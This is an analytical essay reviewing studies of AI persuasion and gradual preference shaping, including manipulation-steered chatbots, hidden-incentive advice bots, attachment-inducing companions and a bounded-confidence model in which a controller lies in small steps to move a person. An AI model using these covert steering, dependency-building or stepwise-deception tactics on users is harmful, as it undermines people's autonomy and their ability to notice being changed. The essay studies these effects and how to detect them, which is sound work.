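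In the policy experiments, participants rated their support for a proposal, such as letting the British police use live facial recognition in public. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that worked quickly but left many users groggy and a slower one with few side effects. The researchers then offered them ways to act on their views, including signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. The charities, funds and supplements were all invented, but participants learned this only at the end.

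The counts in the study give the following percentages. The first three rows include only people who started on the opposite side from the one the model or the cards favoured.

| Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Moved most of the money to the other fund | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Switched to the other supplement | 55% | 41% | 46% |
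| Signed a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated to a policy campaign | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Invested the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Gave up bonus money for a supplement trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not, and a ratio of 1 means the conversation did no better than the cards. Explicit steering multiplied the odds of changing sides by 2.10 in public policy, 3.44 in finance and 1.42 in health. Its effects on behaviour were smaller. It multiplied the odds of signing a petition by 1.34 and of investing the bonus by 1.52. The differences in donations and supplement trials were small enough to be due to chance.

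Even the behavioural effects may partly reflect changes in opinion. The petition always matched the participant's final view, and the researchers counted signatures that supported the model's goal. A model that persuaded more people would therefore collect more signatures even if it made nobody more willing to sign. Participants who invested their bonus were backing their own final plan, and they might have done so simply because discussing it had made them more confident.

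The researchers call every change of opinion a change in "belief", but only some of the opinions they measured are beliefs in the ordinary sense, and none of the measures tests people's values. The health measure is a preference between two products. The finance measure is a choice, but participants were trying to maximise profit, so it depends heavily on what they believed about the funds. Support for a policy mixes beliefs about its effects with preferences about which effects matter.

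The results also varied by subject and country, so a single figure for how manipulative a model is would hide these differences. In health, the model under non-explicit steering was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Participants found the model less helpful and more repetitive on health than on other subjects, possibly because of its built-in safeguards. The health cards were also written like customer reviews, which may have made them unusually convincing. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or America in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their views on health and policy, but more likely to commit to action.

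The main finding is that more frequent attempts at manipulation did not clearly change more people's minds. In the policy conversations, another language model labelled the replies and found manipulative cues in 30.3% of them under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. But 49% of opponents changed sides under explicit steering and 46% under non-explicit steering, a difference that could easily be chance.

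In the other two domains, telling the model to manipulate sometimes did help. It persuaded 55% of people to switch supplements when told to manipulate, compared with 41% when it wasn't. In finance, it also strengthened more people's existing choices. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so we can't tell whether a higher rate of cues explains these differences.

Policy conversations were less likely to change people when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on people's surroundings. These correlations don't establish that guilt trips backfire, because the researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, and the model may have resorted to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting.

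A developer therefore needs to count both cues and changed minds. If it counted only cues, it would judge the model under non-explicit steering to be more than three times safer on policy, although that model changed nearly as many minds. If it counted only changed minds, it would miss a model that constantly tries to frighten people but rarely persuades them. Akbulut and colleagues consider such attempts harmful in themselves, because they undermine a person's ability to reason whether or not she gives in.

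### Manipulative wording is a poor guide to changed beliefs

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found a similar gap using other people's tests for manipulation. They had 1,035 people in Britain and America ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example about loneliness or whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a harmful hidden incentive, such as making the user more dependent on it. In others it had a hidden incentive to benefit the user, or no hidden incentive. Participants rated a related statement before and after the conversation, such as "Companies generally act in users' best interests".

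Their ratings moved by an average of about 16 points on a 100-point scale, but some rose and others fell, and the median change was close to zero. The researchers then scored the conversations with methods from four earlier projects on detecting manipulation, deception or unethical persuasion. Eight of the nine resulting measures had no significant correlation with how far the ratings moved. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.137.

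These methods may still be good at identifying manipulative language, which is what most of them are for, but we can't use them to predict which conversations will change someone. Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to predict each participant's final rating from the conversation and her starting point. The predicted and actual changes were moderately correlated (0.38 to 0.46). The best model's predictions were off by about 14 points on average, compared with about 16 points for predicting that nobody would change.

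This study measured only beliefs, and only immediately after the conversation. A person who comes to think companies act in her interests may share more of her data, but the researchers did not observe whether participants did.

### Winning by the number of claims

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the best evidence on why these conversations work, if manipulative cues are a poor guide to success. It compared several AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, the persuaders argued for positions on British policy. The people they were trying to persuade did not know whether they were talking with a human or an AI.

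The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each, and could win up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat. The AI shifted views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers, and 8.2 more than ordinary people. Of those who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, roughly the same share as changed sides on policy in the DeepMind experiments.

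Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching did not make them significantly more persuasive. The AI normally wrote nearly 300 words at once, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers then slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters', its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

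Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of claims explains the difference. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across the 13 groups of conversations they compared, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. These figures are for group averages, so they don't show how well claim counts predict an individual's response. The experiment with the restricted AI is better evidence, though it changed the speed and length of the messages along with the number of claims.

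It is debatable whether overwhelming someone with claims is manipulation. The AI argued openly for its position, and some of its claims were true and useful. But few people can check 37 claims in 15 minutes, and the participants were very bad at noticing false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

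The answer depends on why the number of claims matters, which the experiments don't establish. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person cares about. In that case the AI is engaging her reasoning, as a well-prepared friend would. Or she may stop weighing the claims and assume that anyone with so many arguments must be right. The AI would then be bypassing her reasoning, even if it had never tried to trick her.

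In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control conversation, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised it by less than 7 pence. This was a single choice with little at stake, and it doesn't show that anyone came to care more about children. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation. The AI's effect on policy views also fell, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months.

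### Can one conversation change a value?

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports a study in which 53 people in Hong Kong rated eight minor wrongs from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes his relative despite her poor work, and in another, a teacher hits a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler. Participants discussed four of the cases for five minutes each with a chatbot that covertly tried to shift their ratings. After rating each of the other four, they chatted about something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

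The chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. At 5 it chose a direction at random. Among the 26 participants whom it pushed in both directions and who completed the follow-up, the average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44 where the chatbot argued for strictness and fell from 7.49 to 7.10 where it argued for leniency. Two weeks later these averages were 4.67 and 6.97. The control ratings stayed at about 5.4 throughout.

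Both shifts were towards the middle of the scale, which makes it less impressive that the same people moved in both directions. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them. Someone who gives the manager an 8 on a bad morning will probably give him less next time, whatever the conversation in between was about. The study's overall index of persuasion makes this problem worse. For the moral conversations, it counts movement in the chatbot's direction as positive, so drift from both ends adds up, whereas for the control conversations it counts rises as positive and falls as negative, so the same drift cancels out.

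The researchers checked for drift by splitting the control ratings into high and low starting scores. Immediately after the conversations, only the ratings the chatbot had targeted had moved significantly, so drift does not explain the immediate effect. The follow-up is less clear, because by then control ratings that had started above 5 had also fallen, while the targeted ones had held steady. The researchers took this steadiness as a sign that the persuasion had lasted, but the gap between targeted and control ratings had narrowed.

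Another problem with the comparison is that participants spent five minutes thinking about the manager in one condition and about pets in the other. Discussing a case with anyone might make a person's view of it more moderate. To separate the effect of the chatbot's aim from the effect of reflection, the researchers would have needed a chatbot that discussed the same cases without pushing in either direction.

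The printed effect sizes are also unreliable. Cohen's d expresses a difference in standard deviations, and when the same people take part in both conditions, one can calculate it by dividing the t statistic by the square root of the number of people. For the main comparison, t(50) = 3.514 with 51 people gives an effect of about 0.49, but the paper reports 0.181.

Other figures err in the opposite direction. For the stricter ratings, the printed effect grows from 1.576 after the conversation to 2.269 two weeks later, and the researchers conclude from such figures that the effect strengthened over time. But the printed numbers match the reported averages and p-values only if they are the standard deviations of the changes. Dividing the average changes by them gives effects of about 0.79 after the conversation and 0.65 two weeks later for strictness, and 0.54 and 0.51 for leniency. These effects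 are still sizeable for a five-minute chat, but they did not grow.

The claim that participants were unaware of the influence has little support. The researchers inferred it because participants rated the moral chatbot and the control chatbot as about equally likeable and convincing. But someone can notice that a chatbot is trying to change their mind and still like it. With only 53 participants, the study could also have missed a real difference in the ratings.

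Of the five studies, this one comes closest to measuring values, because participants judged what is right and wrong. But the researchers asked about the same eight cases each time, so they could not tell whether any broader standard had changed. We don't know, for example, whether someone who judged the manager more leniently would also have judged a mayor more leniently for giving his brother a contract. Even within the eight cases, participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed much less consistently than their ratings of immorality.

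## How many small influences change preferences over time

The AI that out-argued champion debaters changed people's policy views, but most of that effect wore off within about ten months. The influence of Ruth's assistant doesn't have to last that long, because the assistant talks to her again the next evening. It can also choose what she sees, become something she would miss, take over judgements she used to make herself, and adjust to tastes it helped form. Researchers have mostly studied these processes one at a time.

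### Choosing what a person sees

Ruth may reject any recipe her assistant suggests that she dislikes. If all the suggestions are meatless, she will still end up cooking without meat, and she will feel that she chose each dinner herself, which in a sense she did. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated AI assistant, describes the same effect with arguments. The writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they were choosing from what the assistant presented. The researchers caution that their work is not strictly causal.

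Experiments show that such suggestions can change opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had configured to argue for one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in the posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the writers' answers to a survey afterwards.

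Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and her colleagues ran two experiments, with 2,582 people in all, for *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The issues included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People's attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants noticed neither the bias nor its effect on them.

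Part of the effect seems to come from the act of writing. The assistant influenced people more than the same suggestions shown as static text. The researchers concluded that people were partly persuading themselves by putting the assistant's views into their own writing. This fits the earlier finding that people often come to agree with answers that researchers have secretly altered.

Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result for chatbots that treat whatever the user has done as justified. This may be because Ruth can learn from a warning that her list of recipes is slanted, but not what is missing from it.

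In the writing experiments, people answered the survey soon after using the assistant. The results show that one small influence can work without the person noticing, but not whether many such influences add up.

### Talking to the same chatbot every day

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested repetition directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They modified the language model Llama-3.1-70B with a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers that strengthens or weakens a trait when added to the model's internal activity. The trait was relationship-seeking, which included joking, simulating emotion, claiming lived experience and acting invested in the user. They applied the vector at five strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1), producing versions of the model that ranged from cold and formal to effusive. At 0, the model behaved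 normally.

The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults, of whom 1,996 began the conversations and 1,820 reached the final session. They randomly assigned each person one version of the model to talk with for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed personal and emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session, and most of them answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

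In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions (0.5 and 1) 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones (−0.5 and −1). By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points, because engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking versions and rose by 0.19 for the others. People rated the two kinds about equally helpful throughout.

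So repetition did not simply make people like the chatbot more. Developers often compare versions in single conversations when they collect ratings for training. A developer who did that with these versions would overestimate how much people would still prefer the friendly ones a month later.

### Wanting it more while enjoying it less

Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, because people sometimes keep seeking an experience they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues measured wanting in two main ways. Each Friday, people rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, a feeling the researchers call separation distress. Before and after the four weeks, people rated how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future, from "I will never do this" to "I will certainly do this".

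The table gives the average differences between the friendly and cold versions in the four-week study, all on 100-point scales.

| What people rated | Friendly versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.40 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 (no clear difference) |
| Feeling connected to it and understood | +10.34 |
| Separation distress | +6.04 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.48 |
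| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship | +5.83 |

Separation distress rose by 1.92 points a week across all versions of the chatbot, and somewhat faster with the friendly ones, mainly because of a jump in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. Yet people felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, and this decline was also steeper with the friendly versions.

They seemed to get little in return. The friendly versions improved people's mood slightly more than the cold versions did during each conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month. The friendly versions had no discernible effect on emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04). People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, but more interest in future AI companionship.

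The version at 0.5 on the friendliness scale produced the most attachment and the greatest wish for future companionship, while the most effusive version put people off. When the researchers placed 100 commercial models on the same scale, the median model released in 2025 scored 0.28, and newer models tended to be friendlier. If that trend continues, ordinary chatbots will move closer to the level that produced the most attachment, even if no one designs them as companions.

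This is close to a direct test of preference change. The researchers asked people about their desire for AI companionship, randomly assigned the influence, and asked again. The system itself supplies that companionship, so a developer who rewarded a chatbot for repeat use would benefit from the change. People don't seem to have learned that AI companionship is useful or good for them, because they found the friendly versions no more helpful and were no healthier for using them. They may have learned that it can be pleasant, though, since the friendly versions were still slightly more engaging at the end.

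The 5.83 points are a gap between two groups, and the cold versions may have produced some of it by putting people off. People were also only predicting what they would do, and nobody checked whether they did it. The result was less clear when the researchers observed an actual choice. At the end of the study, people could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did, but the friendly versions did not produce significantly more goodbyes overall than the cold ones.

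Among people who had only one session, a friendly version of the AI had no detectable effect on the wish for AI companionship (+1.29 points). The larger effect in the four-week group could be due to repetition or to timing, because the researchers questioned that group on its last day of using the AI and the single-session group after a month without it. They also did not randomly assign people to the two studies. The same problems affect the finding that a friendly version made people more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious after four weeks, but not after a single session.

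The researchers also sorted people by whether their liking and wanting of the AI had risen or fallen over the month. About 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. Combined with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies rates of about 25% with the friendly version and 21% with the cold one. Most cases therefore had some other cause, which may include random variation in the ratings. The effect was larger when a friendly version also discussed personal matters, with one extra case for every 11 people.

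Attachment may also carry over from one system to another. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 users of the companion apps Replika or Character.ai to talk with a new, fairly plain chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first, people saw it differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. Those who thought highly of their own companion also tended to think highly of the new chatbot.

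That suggests people arrive with expectations that a new chatbot can quickly come to fit. It is weaker evidence than Kirk's trial, because everyone used the same chatbot and only 84 people were left by the fourth week. People who hadn't warmed to the chatbot may have been more likely to drop out. It was also instructed to act as an AI companion and had access to earlier conversations, so it was less generic than the researchers make it sound.

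### Handing over value judgements

Someone who lets another party decide what is fair or kind may gradually adopt that party's standards. Suppose Ruth asks her AI assistant every night whether her sister has treated her badly. The first answer might only settle a quarrel, but after a hundred answers she may be judging her sister and other people by standards she never examined.

Sharma and colleagues looked for this kind of delegation, among other things, in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the team had language models classify the conversations by "disempowerment potential", or how much opportunity each one gave the AI to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

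Sharma and colleagues compare the potential for distortion to a doctor's position. A doctor controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes her understanding of her own illness, so the doctor could mislead her, but whether that happens depends on what the doctor does. Similarly, a user who tells an AI that she trusts only its ethical guidance creates severe potential for distortion, even if she would have reached all of its answers herself. Actual harm occurs only if one of the distortions happens.

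Severe potential of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The most common kind, distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

The value judgements that users delegated to the AI were often about people in their lives. In one group of conversations, users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner loved them, sometimes over more than a hundred exchanges. The AI called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave. Users seldom pushed back. They usually delegated about as much at the end of these conversations as at the start, whereas conversations about distorted beliefs tended to escalate.

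The researchers also looked for actual harm, and found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users, for instance, had sent a message the AI had drafted and then regretted it, writing that "it wasn't me". The researchers found no actual distortion of value judgements, but this is weak evidence that none occurred. They could usually recognise it only if a user expressed regret in the same conversation, which someone who had fully adopted the AI's standards would not do.

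These rates are per conversation, but gradual change happens to a person over many conversations. If conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs were spread evenly among users, someone who had one conversation a day would encounter one about every three and a half years. But they are probably concentrated among a few people who have many of them. Sharma and colleagues could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next, so they could not tell whether small distortions accumulated.

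To study approval, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, and this held for all three kinds. Approval was well below average when there were signs that users had acted or judged against their own values. It stayed above average when there were signs that they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false, so developers can't rely on users to report an influence they haven't noticed.

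Conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The cause is unknown. Anthropic had recently released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase happened over several months. Riskier topics also became more common, though the rates rose within those topics too. Users may have become more willing to confide in the AI, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Because people choose whether to rate a conversation, the trend may not hold for ordinary use.

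### Adapting to tastes the system helped to form

When a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear, it can send enough drivers there to fill it. Computer scientists call a prediction performative when it changes the thing it predicts. Recommendations can be performative too. Suppose Ruth's assistant predicts that she will want beans and lists them first, and she cooks them partly because they come first. If the developer then retrains the assistant on her choices, it will treat them as evidence that she likes beans and recommend beans more often.

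Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a way to measure how far a company can steer people. Let U be the group of people who use the service. For each person u, let z(u) be the data about her as things stand, such as the minutes a week she spends on bean recipes. Let z_f(u) be what those data would be if the company took action f, such as adopting a new ranking. The company's performative power is then:

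P = sup_f (1/|U|) Σ_u E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here, dist measures the difference between the two sets of data, E averages over chance, and sup_f picks out the action with the greatest effect. Suppose an app has four users, and the most influential ranking available would change the time they spend on bean recipes by +25, +10, −5 and 0 minutes a week. Ignoring direction, the changes average 10 minutes, so the company's power is 10. An investigator who tests only one ranking finds only a minimum for the company's power, since another ranking might have a larger effect. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the measure can be used to estimate what a platform could do and to assess what it has already done.

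A company can improve its predictions by learning what people do or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues separate the two with an equation. Let φ be the model in use when the company collected its data, and θ the new model it is considering. R(φ, θ) is the average error that θ makes on people who have been living with φ. The error after the company deploys θ is:

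R(θ, θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)]

The first term on the right is the error on existing data, which ordinary learning reduces. The bracket is the change in error caused by θ changing people's behaviour. A company that steers will accept a larger first term if the bracket falls by more than the first term rises. Hardt and colleagues prove that performative power limits how much a company can gain this way, provided that small changes in the data don't cause large jumps in the error. If the company has little power, it does about as well by learning as by steering.

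This helps resolve the disagreement between Stuart Russell, who thought that recommenders make users more predictable, and the reader who replied that the gain would be negligible. The reader is right about platforms with little performative power. Russell's account holds only if a platform has a lot of this power and uses it.

A company can gradually shape what people want without understanding anyone's mind. Companies often run A/B tests, trying two versions of a product on different groups of users and keeping the one that performs better. They measure each version after it has affected its users. If a version wins partly because it has made its users easier to please, the company will adopt it without knowing why it won.

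In a theoretical model, Hardt and colleagues found that performative power is greatest for a monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each individual. Two companies that offer perfect substitutes may have none. However, the people in this model deliberately adjust their behaviour to get a better result from the algorithm, as a video creator might do to improve her ranking. Competition protects people who know what an algorithm rewards and can switch to another company. It may do less for Ruth, who hasn't noticed any influence and thinks she has simply gone off meat.

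Viewers tend to follow recommendations, and Hardt and colleagues cite field measurements of how much an item's position on a screen affects whether people consume it. Since a platform can reorder its items, these effects set a minimum for its performative power. They are evidence that platforms can change what people consume, but not that platforms change what people want. To test for that, researchers could randomly give users different recommendations for several months, then offer everyone the same choices away from the platform. A positive result would show that a platform could change tastes, but we would need evidence from inside the company to know whether its system had learned to do so for profit.

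*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that an AI can pass a bias on to people, though in perception rather than preference. Participants judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. They had a small bias at first, which faded with practice. Next, they gave an answer and then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed, compared with 0.3% when it agreed, and interacting with it increased their own bias. But people who defer to an AI about faces, where it might be more accurate, may not defer to it about what they like.

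### From weeks to years

A month-long trial can show that an influence exists and which direction it works in, but it is a poor basis for projecting what will happen over years. If separation distress kept rising by 1.92 points a week, it would rise by about 100 points in a year, the full range of the scale. If the gap in engagement kept shrinking at the rate seen in the trial, it would disappear after about eleven more sessions, and people would then start to prefer the cold versions. The trial ended too soon to show whether they would.

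The total effect of many small influences depends heavily on how quickly each one fades. Suppose Ruth's AI assistant moves her one point a week along a 100-point scale from loving meat to hating it. If nothing fades, she will have moved 4 points after four weeks and 52 after a year. If a tenth of her accumulated shift fades each week, she will have moved about 3.4 points after four weeks and about 10 after a year. She will then stay there, because she loses as much each week as she gains. The two cases differ by about half a point at the end of a four-week trial, which few trials could detect, but by about 42 points after a year.

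Gradual shaping could be stronger or weaker in ordinary use than in a trial. The versions in Kirk's trial stayed the same for the whole month, whereas commercial developers keep updating their systems in response to how people react. The trial therefore left out most of the feedback that could strengthen gradual shaping. But the researchers paid people to come back every weekday. Outside a trial, someone who gets bored can stop, and her friends, her job and other apps influence her too. A wish for AI company is also much narrower than a value, so we can infer little from a month of changes in that wish about how values change over years.

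Researchers could estimate how quickly the effects fade by ending the conversations after four weeks and questioning people again several months later. Kirk and colleagues followed up after a month without the AI, but only with the people who had talked with it once.

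## Which route is harder to notice, resist and undo

Gradual shaping tends to provoke less resistance than a large, sudden push, but it also gives people time to notice the change and respond. Which of these matters more depends on how a person checks what is happening to her and on whether the people around her are changing too.

### A person who rejects large changes

A simple model with made-up numbers illustrates how small steps can succeed where a large one fails. Ruth's preference for meatless dinners runs from 0 (she wants meat every night) to 1 (she never wants it). She starts at 0.20 and rejects any single change above 0.10.

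If her assistant tries to move her to 0.80 in one step of 0.60, she rejects the step and stays where she is. If it instead moves her in twelve steps of 0.05, each is half the largest step she tolerates, so she accepts all twelve and ends up at 0.80.

Ruth would do better to compare each new position with her starting point instead of with the previous step. With the same tolerance, she would accept two steps, which take her to 0.30, and reject the third. But this check measures only distance, so it would stop her at the same place even if she had come to want less meat for her own reasons, after a year of visiting farms and reading about animals. If she applied the check to everything, she would never change her mind very much.

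A milder version would make Ruth stop and think whenever she was about to move more than 0.10 from her starting point. If she approved the move, she would measure the next changes from her new position. She would therefore review four moves, to 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. But the earlier steps would already have changed the person doing the reviewing. By the last review she would be at 0.75, and moving to 0.80 would seem minor to her, though a year earlier she would have flatly refused to go that far.

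Her memory of where she started may drift too. If she always remembers her starting point as halfway between the real one and her current position, the check against it stops her at the fourth step instead of the third. Her remembered starting point would have to shift about nine tenths of the way to her current position before all twelve steps got through, so even a poor memory gives her some protection. A written record would be better, as long as it isn't kept by the assistant, which could falsify it.

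### Moving people who ignore distant opinions

Mathematicians have studied a closely related model called bounded confidence. Each person holds an opinion between 0 and 1 and ignores any opinion further than a distance ε from her own. At each step, she moves to the average of the opinions she doesn't ignore, including her own. *Optimal Opinion Control* (Hegselmann, König and colleagues, 2014) added a controller, an agent that states one opinion per step, sincerely or not, to bring as many people as possible into a target range.

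Suppose Ruth starts at 0.20, listens only to the controller, and ignores any opinion more than ε = 0.10 from her own. If the controller tells her every day that it wants her at 0.80, she never moves, because 0.80 is too far from 0.20. If it instead claims to hold an opinion 0.10 above her current one, she moves halfway towards it, which is 0.05. Twelve such claims bring her to 0.80.

Hegselmann and colleagues prove a more general result. If all the starting opinions and the whole target range lie at least ε from both ends of the scale, a controller can bring n people into the range within (2n + 1)/ε + 2 steps. For Ruth alone that limit is 32 steps, though twelve are enough. If she were more narrow-minded, with an ε of 0.05, she would only take longer to move, needing 24 steps.

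The controller succeeds by misstating its opinion. Hegselmann and colleagues mention a possible moral rule that would allow it to state only opinions close to its own. A controller whose true opinion was 0.80, and who had to stay within 0.10 of it, could never state an opinion close enough to Ruth's for her to listen.

These results depend on people ignoring views far from their own. In the older DeGroot model, each person averages over everyone with fixed weights, so an extreme statement shifts opinion more than a mild one and the blunt route is quicker. Real people seem to fall somewhere between the two models. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI won over many opponents of a policy by arguing for it openly, so those opponents can't have been ignoring distant views.

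People may tolerate less change at once on subjects that matter more to them. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) cites decades of research in which people gave up weakly held attitudes fairly easily but defended moral views and views tied to their identity. It also cites studies of debates and online forums in which the effect of appeals built up over several turns, even among people with entrenched opinions. Ruth might let her assistant change her taste in pasta sauce in one evening but need a year of small steps to change her views on meat.

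Neither model allows for reactance, psychologists' term for the urge to restore a freedom that seems threatened. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) expects some people to react this way to AI systems that seem to watch or direct them. A failed blunt attempt might therefore leave Ruth wanting steak more than before. Reactance is a weaker defence against gradual shaping, because she has to notice the threat before she can react to it.

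### When a slow change is safer

If the change takes a year, Ruth has time to think, talk to her sister and switch to another assistant, whereas a sudden change may be over before anyone can object.

*New circumstances, new values?* illustrates the danger with a pleasant ten-minute conversation between people who disagree. Hardly anyone objects to such a conversation, but a sufficiently capable AI might be able to use one to brainwash someone, which most people think is very wrong. Her willingness to chat would then not be evidence of whether she accepted the result. One commenter replied that there is no puzzle here, because people approve of conversations only with partners who can't damage them. That may be so, but it doesn't help someone who can't tell whether her partner could damage her.

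The first model's threshold assumes Ruth judges a change before it takes effect. If a conversation changes her standards first, she compares 0.80 with 0.80 and finds nothing to reject. This is the best argument for fearing the sudden route more, but it requires an AI that can change a person far more in ten minutes than any chatbot has in an experiment.

The argument for slow change also holds only under certain conditions. Time helps Ruth only if she has something to compare herself with, such as a diary or a friend who uses a different assistant. If all her friends use the same assistant, they may have drifted along with her, and comparing notes will falsely reassure them. She also has to be able to leave, which may be harder after a year than at the start if she has grown attached to the chatbot, as the rise in separation distress during the four-week trial of friendly chatbots suggests.

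### Noticing a change and finding its cause

A step of 0.05 is hard to notice from one day to the next but easier to detect in monthly averages. Suppose Ruth's liking for meatless dinners varies randomly by about 0.10 from day to day. A single step would be lost in that variation, whereas a jump of 0.60 would be obvious. But suppose the assistant moves her one step a month and she rates her dinner every night. If the daily variations are independent, two monthly averages would typically differ by only about 0.026 by chance. One step is nearly twice that, and the year's total change of 0.60 is more than twenty times that.

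So gradual shaping is hard to notice from one day to the next but easy to see in a long record. Few people keep a record of how much they liked their dinners, but the company that runs the assistant may have a complete history of what Ruth looked at, cooked and praised. It would be much better placed than she is to see that she has changed.

A developer who records only users' opinions could miss a change in what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared eight persuasion strategies and found no significant correlation between their effects on attitudes and on behaviour (r = 0.18). With only eight strategies, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, but an earlier study in the same paper, with 15 conditions, also found no significant correlation. In that earlier study, attitudes moved most where people felt they had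 learned most (r = 0.87). The researchers concluded that information changes attitudes but does not explain the changes in behaviour.

Noticing a change is also easier than finding out what caused it. Over a year Ruth may have met a vegetarian, read about a food scandal and watched the price of beef go up. Even if she suspected her assistant, she couldn't repeat the year without it to check. The company could find out by giving some randomly chosen users a neutral menu and comparing them with the rest.

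The cause of a sudden change is usually easier to find because there is one event to examine. But a manipulator can hide the cause by waiting for a crisis. In the blunt and hidden version of Ruth's story, the assistant chose the week of her father's heart attack, so Ruth and her family would naturally attribute her change of mind to his illness.

People also respond to what they think caused a change, even when they are wrong. Jedlička argues that whether AI caused layoffs matters less than whether the public thinks it did. People might make similar mistakes about preferences, blaming an AI for a fashion it only followed and overlooking one it started.

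### How long the effects last and whether they spread

Most evidence on how long AI's influence lasts comes from studies of single sessions. The effect on policy views had mostly disappeared within ten months, and the effect on moral ratings was still present after two weeks. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* contrasts the two-week result with earlier work in which people's conformity to one another faded in about three days, and suggests that AI's influence may last longer. But these results come from different experiments, and the chatbot gave participants arguments, which people may remember for longer than other people's opinions.

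Jakesch and colleagues judged the shift in their co-writing experiment "likely transient". They later explained the study to 1,469 of the participants and gave them a link to a balanced account of social media. Participants spent a median of 109 seconds on the explanation. Explaining the influence is easy after one session with a known bias, but it would be much harder to explain to Ruth which of her dinners that year had changed her and how.

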